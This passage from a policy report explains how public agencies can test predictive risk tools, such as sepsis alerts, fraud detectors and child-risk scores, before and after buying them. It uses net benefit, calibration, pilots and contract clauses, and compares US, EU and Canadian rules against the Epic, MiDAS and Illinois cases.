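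The counts in this example come from the Yale comparison of deterioration scores. At the moderate-risk threshold, eCART detected 13,989 deteriorations and raised false alarms in 59,772 of 362,926 stays. Its net benefit at *p* = 0.1 is 0.0385 − 0.1647/9, or about 0.020. The table repeats the calculation for NEWS and Epic's index, and for the stricter threshold Edelson and colleagues also tested.

| | Moderate threshold, *p* = 0.1 | Stricter threshold, *p* = 0.1 | Stricter threshold, *p* = 0.2 |
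|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| NEWS | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Alert for every patient | −0.060 | −0.060 | −0.193 |

A net benefit of 0.020 is equivalent to catching 20 deteriorations per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. The equivalent figures are 8 for NEWS and 5 for Epic's index at the moderate threshold. All three are better than no alerts, and far better than alerting for every patient.

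The second column shows that a hospital willing to accept nine false alarms per deterioration would do better with the stricter threshold, whichever score it chose. In the third column, where four false alarms offset one true case, Epic's index moves slightly ahead of NEWS. It raised alerts in 13,495 fewer stays at that threshold, which matters more when false alarms are weighted more heavily. Because eCART leads throughout, a buyer choosing between eCART and NEWS would not need to settle on an exact value of *p*, but one choosing between NEWS and Epic's index would.

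Agencies may find *p* hard to set, but they can think of it as the PPV above which a system is better than flagging nobody. An office might choose *p* = 0.1 for asking a claimant to send one more document, since nine unnecessary requests for each justified one would do little harm. For stopping someone's income it might choose 0.9, so that one wrongful suspension counts as much as nine correct ones. A flag that is right 15% of the time, like MiDAS's automated findings, would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

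Reasonable people will choose different thresholds. When clinicians from different countries discussed Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian tumour model, they proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. The evaluator can report net benefit across such a range. A hospital would also care about how many alerts staff receive and how early the warning comes, but the calculation above counts each stay once, regardless of the number of alerts, and does not account for timing.

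### Calibration and subgroups

The evaluator should check calibration most carefully around the alert threshold. If a model's risk estimates are twice the real risk, a 10% threshold will flag people whose real risk is 5%. Van Calster and colleagues note that such errors can make using a model worse than using none. They ask for four results in every evaluation: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of how the scores of cases and non-cases overlap.

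The evaluator should repeat the main checks for each group the system might treat differently. When a third party does the testing, the UK guidance advises councils to require accuracy rates for different groups as well as for the whole population. If a minority makes up a tenth of the 369 true cases, the sensitivity estimate for that group is based on about 37 people and has a margin of error near 16 percentage points. The test plan should therefore say in advance which groups matter most and collect extra cases for them. It should also say which kind of error to equalise across groups, since different measures of bias can give opposite results, as they did in Amsterdam.

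A gap in accuracy between groups can come from differences in how common the condition is, as well as from the model itself. Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model varied with how common sepsis was in each group. Beyond that, they saw no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

### The pilot with staff

An accurate early warning score may not change what happens to patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one randomised trial of such a score in which individual patients were the unit of comparison, although hundreds of hospitals were already using scores of this kind. In that trial, transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups.

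A pilot should measure decisions and outcomes, preferably against a randomly chosen control group that gets the simplest alternative. That alternative could be a plain count of earlier reports, which the Colorado trial lacked. The UK guidance also suggests interviewing and watching staff to find out how often they use the tool, which parts they use, and whether they use it as intended.

The pilot is also the step most likely to reveal a hidden objective like the one behind Practice Fusion's alert, because it measures what staff do.

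### Retesting after updates

A pass applies only to the version tested. When the supplier releases a new version, the evaluator can test it on the stored cases, look closely at every case where the flag changed, and then run it silently alongside the old version for a few weeks. If the same cases are used repeatedly, the supplier may tune its product to them, so the agency should keep them hidden from the supplier and replace some each year.

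A retest is also needed after changes outside the software, because a new form, a change in benefit rules or a new laboratory machine can alter the inputs. Coston and colleagues add that people may change their behaviour in response to a model's predictions. Checking a small random sample of unflagged cases every year will show whether the system has started to miss more cases.

### Who should run the test, and who should pay

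The evaluator should have no financial interest in the product or its competitors, and should not report to the manager who chose it. The UK guidance suggests using academics, charities or specialist companies, particularly for high-risk or controversial tools. An agency's own analysts can do the early steps well, since they know how staff enter the data, but someone from outside should check their plan and repeat the main calculation.

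The supplier can contribute to the cost but should not choose the evaluator, and the evaluator's fee must not depend on the result. There is also a case for state or national funding, because most of what a test saves may go to people outside the agency. In the earlier example, a state or national government has more reason than the benefits office to pay for the test.

The evaluator needs a log of every score with the time and system version, the outcomes, and the records as they stood when the system produced each score. They also need a full list of inputs, because label leakage is hard to find without one. They don't need the model's formula. They can work on the agency's computers so that no personal records leave the building.

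The right to publish matters as much as access, because without it a report can stay hidden for years, as the audit of Chile's child-alert model did. A fair rule gives the supplier a few weeks to point out factual errors and trade secrets but no power to block the report. For prediction models in health, the report can follow *TRIPOD+AI*, a 2024 checklist of what such a study should disclose. Following the checklist makes a study easier to judge but does not show that the model works.

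### Contract clauses that make testing possible

Most of these rights are easiest to get before the agency signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

| Clause | What it secures |
|---|---|
| The agency may run the product silently on its own cases before committing to buy | A test before staff and budgets depend on the product |
| The supplier states the exact outcome predicted, the inputs, and whom the development data cover | Checks for poor proxies, leakage and missing groups |
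| The supplier freezes the version during the test and gives notice of later changes | Results that apply to the product in use |
| The agency can return to the previous version | A way out if an update makes the system worse |
| The agency keeps the log of scores | Retesting, and comparison with other products |
| The evaluator may publish the results, good or bad | Evidence that other buyers can use |
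| The agency may leave without penalty if the system misses its pass marks | A stopping rule that the agency can afford to follow |

The UK guidance covers part of this list. It advises councils to require suppliers by contract to disclose how representative their data are, test accuracy on a representative sample of the local population, and test for fair outcomes. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* covers version control, openness about changes, and procedures for handling incidents and restoring an earlier version. A small town may lack the bargaining power to get all seven clauses. If it can get only two, the silent run and the exit without penalty are probably the most valuable, because together they let the town discover a bad product and drop it.

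### Small agencies, delay and rare outcomes

A small agency can't afford every step, but the cheapest ones come first. It costs almost nothing to ask what a model predicts and how often that outcome occurs locally, and one employee can check 100 flags in a few weeks.

Agencies with too few cases to test a system alone can share the work. An agency that handles 3,000 cases a year at a base rate of 3.3% sees about 99 true cases, so it would need almost four years to reach the required 369. Four such agencies together could reach it in one. Riley and colleagues recommend combining data in this way. Agencies can do so without moving personal records, as in Wong and colleagues' study, where four health systems each ran the same analysis on their own patients and shared only the results. A university, a state auditor or a coalition of cities could offer this as a standing service, with a common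 test plan and ready-made baselines. Each agency would still need a short local check, because the four health systems' results showed that a threshold that suits one buyer may be useless to another.

Delay does harm if the system works, because people go without its help during the test. For hospital alerts, the wait is short. At the rates in Wong and colleagues' study, Emory's six hospitals would have collected 369 sepsis cases in about 12 days, Michigan's in about five weeks and MetroHealth's in 11 weeks. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* describes how to limit the wait by estimating how much net benefit an agency can expect to gain from a larger test. The agency can stop when additional cases are unlikely to change its decision.

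When the outcome takes two years to appear, as with reoffending or entry into care, most of the testing has to rely on old records. A silent run can still confirm that the data arrive correctly and that the scores look as expected. It can also track an earlier event linked to the final outcome, as *AI as an intervention* suggests for medicine. A child-protection agency might count new reports within 60 days, although these are themselves a proxy.

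Rare outcomes are the hardest problem. If one child in 1,000 comes to severe harm, finding 369 cases would take about 369,000 children. The evaluator doesn't have to score them all, because sensitivity depends only on the true cases. They can gather every known case from several years and several agencies, score each one using only information recorded before the harm, and add a random sample of other children to estimate the false alarms. But if there are only 40 known cases, the sensitivity estimate will still have a margin of error of about 15 points. If no possible test could show that a product predicts child deaths, an agency should not pay for it on the basis of that claim. The product may still be worth testing as a way to choose which files get a second look.

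### When staff act on the scores

A score's accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff respond to it. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment prevents 15 of these deteriorations. The records will show the other 25, so the alert's PPV will appear to be 25% instead of 40%, and it will appear even lower if staff prevent more.

The error can also be in the opposite direction, for example when an agency judges a fraud model only on the people it investigated. Wong and colleagues describe changes in clinicians' behaviour after a system is launched as a recognised problem with no standard solution.

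A silent run avoids both errors, but it ends when the system goes live. After that, the agency can hide the scores for a small random share of cases and let staff handle those as they did before. The hidden cases show how accurate the scores still are, and comparing them with the rest shows whether the scores help anyone. If staff object to hiding an alert that could save a life, a hospital can instead introduce the system one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

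## Whether current rules would have caught these failures

An agency can run all of these checks voluntarily, but none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or Canada requires all of them. Some require a test before use, and Canada's requires an expert review that the public can read. None requires a comparison with a short formula or a checklist.

### Two US federal memoranda

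The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that reoffending scores, crime forecasts, patient risk scores and benefit-fraud detectors qualify. It does not list child-protection screening, but the general definition could cover it.

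Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The test must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", but OMB sets no pass mark, sample size or measure of accuracy. The assessment must describe the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a baseline, but the comparison can be qualitative. An agency could write that a fraud detector will save staff time without counting how much fraud its staff find unaided.

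An independent reviewer must then examine the assessment. The reviewer works for the same agency, must not have helped develop the system, and doesn't have to repeat the test. The official accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments but can go ahead regardless.

Under M-25-22, agencies must test products before choosing a supplier "to the greatest extent practicable", and contracts must let them keep evaluating the system. For independent evaluations, the agency must choose the data, which should resemble the cases the system will handle and stay hidden from the vendor. These are good conditions, but the agency may let the vendor run the tests instead. M-25-21 also lets an agency that has no access to a model send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back, which gives the vendor the cases that M-25-22 is meant to keep hidden.

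Neither memorandum requires agencies to publish test results. Contracts are not allowed to stop an agency from sharing them internally, but this protection does not cover releasing them to the public. Agencies do have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

Agencies can avoid the duties in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI adoption, can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, temporary pilots are exempt, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable. This exemption matters more for a live pilot, where an untested system can affect people, than for a silent run.

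### How agencies have complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on a survey of 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update nor replied.

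Some agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duties that come with the high-impact label. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products, which may well be correct for office assistants. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

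The phrase "a principal basis" leaves a lot of room for argument. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but the federal personnel office has advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises Homeland Security for avoiding the stricter label by arguing that a person reviews the output. Under M-25-21, human review does not by itself exempt a system. A score can still help or harm when people are free to ignore it, as Colorado's child-welfare teams were, since those teams made different choices when they had the score.

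Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several unexplained changes. The border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool and erased the tool's published safeguard information. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the tool's safeguard fields.

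ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people's risk of absconding from one to five. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the score probably had not helped as intended, but this was a guess. A published comparison with a simpler method could have settled the question years earlier.

A complete AI inventory would not necessarily have revealed these failures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

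Agencies have rarely used formal waivers. The one FedScoop described excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the Department of Energy had already classed that tool as not high-impact. Agencies seem to have avoided the requirements more often by reclassifying tools as not high-impact.

### The EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in policing and education, according to National Law Review (2026). The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidance before they had to comply.

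Once the duties apply, suppliers will have to test high-risk systems before selling them, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Suppliers will certify their own compliance for most stand-alone systems, while many medical devices need approval from an outside body. The data must suit the setting where the system will be used, but they don't have to come from the buyer. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights, which is different from measuring accuracy. Suppliers must state accuracy in the instructions for use, and those instructions will go into a public database for most systems, with exceptions for policing and migration.

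Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal administrative decisions since 2019, and it includes systems that follow fixed rules. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. Above the lowest level, a qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The expert may come from government, a university, a non-profit organisation or a contractor. The directive doesn't require the expert to run the system on real cases.

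The directive's testing duty focuses on bias and data quality. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) warn that a non-expert could easily accept a poor answer from a vendor. For example, a vendor might show that a reoffending score is equally accurate for Black and white defendants, even though its errors overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants. The directive also required monitoring after launch but specified no measures or schedule.

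### Hospital software and state agencies

In the United States, medical software needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software whose reasoning a clinician can independently check. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated time-critical warnings, such as sepsis alerts, as devices. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation.

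Many devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the required comparison is with that other product rather than a checklist.

A separate federal rule covers certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive model with its record system has had to give hospitals 31 items of information about the model, including the outcome it predicts, its inputs, and whether anyone has validated it externally. The rule does not require any testing. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

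Connecticut's 2023 law bars state agencies from introducing an AI system until they have assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination. A public inventory records whether the agency did the assessment. A system that is equally inaccurate for everyone could pass it.

States could demand more in their contracts, but they seldom do. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3% concerned transparency, such as audit rights, and 2.4% fairness and accountability. These percentages don't show how many contracts protect the buyer, since one good clause can be enough, but they do suggest that testing is rarely a priority.

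### Five questions for each rule

| Rule | Is a test required before use? | Must someone independent of the vendor run it? | Must it use local data? | Must it include a simple baseline? | Must the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memoranda | Yes, for high-impact AI, with waivers and a pilot exemption | No, the vendor may run it | Only similar data, when the agency runs its own evaluation | No, only a comparison with current practice, which can be qualitative | No |
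| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk AI | No, though many medical devices need outside approval | No, but the data must suit the intended setting | No | Partly, as accuracy figures in a public database |
| Canada's directive | Yes, mainly for bias and data quality | No, but an expert must review most systems | Not specified | No | The review or a summary, for most systems |
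| FDA device review | Usually, if the software is a device | No | No | No, often a comparison with a marketed product | Usually a summary |
| US health-record certification | No | No | No | No | No, the vendor informs its customers |
| Connecticut's law | Only an assessment of discrimination | No | No | No | Only whether the agency did the assessment |

The fifth column has no "yes" entries. A supplier could comply with every rule in the table and still sell a risk score that predicts reoffending no better than age and prior convictions do.

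### Epic's first sepsis model

The federal memoranda would not have protected patients at Michigan's university hospital, because they bind only federal agencies. FDA review would have started with Epic's own, more favourable evidence. A good reviewer might have questioned the use of billing codes to identify sepsis, but the review would not have required results from Michigan.

The health-record rule comes closest to exposing the fault, because it would have given hospitals a written description of the model's target and inputs. An analyst could then have noticed that the model used antibiotic orders and learned from codes that reflected doctors' decisions. The hospital would still have had to decide to investigate. The health department has proposed to weaken this rule.

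Mandatory testing on local patients would have revealed the poor performance, as the researchers' ordinary test did in 2021. Exposing the label leakage required a stricter test that excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment. None of the rules in the table specifies that cut-off.

### Michigan's fraud findings

M-25-21 would not have covered MiDAS even if a federal agency had run it, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and MiDAS accused people by applying fixed rules. The definition has no minimum level of complexity, so even a two-input model fitted to data would count as AI, and a federal agency would have had to test it before using it for fraud detection. The EU AI Act also excludes systems based only on rules written by people.

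Canada's directive would have covered a federal system like MiDAS. An expert reading MiDAS's four steps would probably have objected to treating an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. At the higher impact levels, the directive also requires a person to make the final decision. That would have helped, but not enough, because many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when staff had taken part.

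A contract could also have required independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari report that neither the MiDAS contract nor the contract for its replacement, a $78 million system from Deloitte, had meaningful provisions for them. The state apparently didn't fix this weakness even after the scandal.

### Illinois's child-risk scores

Illinois avoided competitive bidding by treating its deal for Rapid Safety Feedback as a grant. An agency could use the same approach to avoid a testing requirement that applies only to purchases. M-25-21 is harder to avoid because it covers AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires.

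If a similar duty had applied to Illinois, a test against real outcomes would have shown that the scores looked like probabilities but were not. But the department might have argued that the duty did not apply, because the scores only helped reviewers choose cases and were not a principal basis for decisions.

A published expert review of the kind Canada requires would probably have caught the error too, because it was visible on the screen. Reviewers would have been less likely to predict that the programme as a whole would not reduce severe maltreatment.

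A duty to check a sample of flags on local cases against what happened would have exposed serious faults in all three systems. M-25-22 comes close to this because it states a preference for realistic data that the vendor cannot see, but it did not exist at the time and would not have bound any of the three buyers.

### The case against stricter duties

A compulsory test could further delay AI purchases, which officials already complain take too long. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, by which time the technology may no longer be new.

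Delay can also push agencies towards purchases with fewer safeguards. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet its deadlines. It then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. If lawmakers add duties only to the slowest purchasing route, more agencies may avoid it. Attaching these duties to the use of a system instead would remove much of this incentive.

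Testing need not be expensive compared with the contract. In a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari cite, the median value was about $1 million and the average length was seven years. The $60,000 test in the earlier invented example would cost 6% of the median contract, and a three-month silent run would take up less than 4% of seven years. Testing could take up a larger share of a small town's contract for a cheap tool. San José limits the burden by approving low-risk systems quickly and reserving full review for high-risk ones. Kim and Kesari also recommend shorter contracts and not renewing any that lack a test.

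A harder problem is the shortage of people who can judge the results. All five agencies GAO interviewed lacked technical experts. Zick and colleagues compare an AI checklist to a pilot's checklist, which helps a trained pilot but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They asked a Harvard research group to find ways to follow the text of one set of guidelines while defeating its purpose. Most of the group's methods involved reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could say its model was too complex to explain, and an inexperienced buyer might not know that a simpler model could be just as accurate.

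Shared testing would help with the cost and the shortage. More than four in five of the state contracts in that collection came through one cooperative purchasing programme, in which a lead state negotiates terms that others can adopt. A lead state could also commission one thorough test for the others.

Stricter duties could still add paperwork without improving systems. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI policies. Stricter duties also give agencies more reason to argue that a system is not high-impact. Zick and colleagues suggest giving every AI system at least a brief check, so that an agency cannot avoid scrutiny just by labeling a system as not high-impact.

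Publishing results makes it easier to spot testing done only as a formality. An agency can tick a box marked "testing completed" without learning anything, and nobody outside can tell. It is much harder to hide a weak product in a short table that gives the number of cases, the base rate, the number of correct and incorrect flags, and the results of a simple method on the same cases. The table would not reveal the supplier's formula or personal records, although agencies would have to withhold very small counts. It could still contain errors or come from a biased sample, so the evaluator would also need to publish the test plan.
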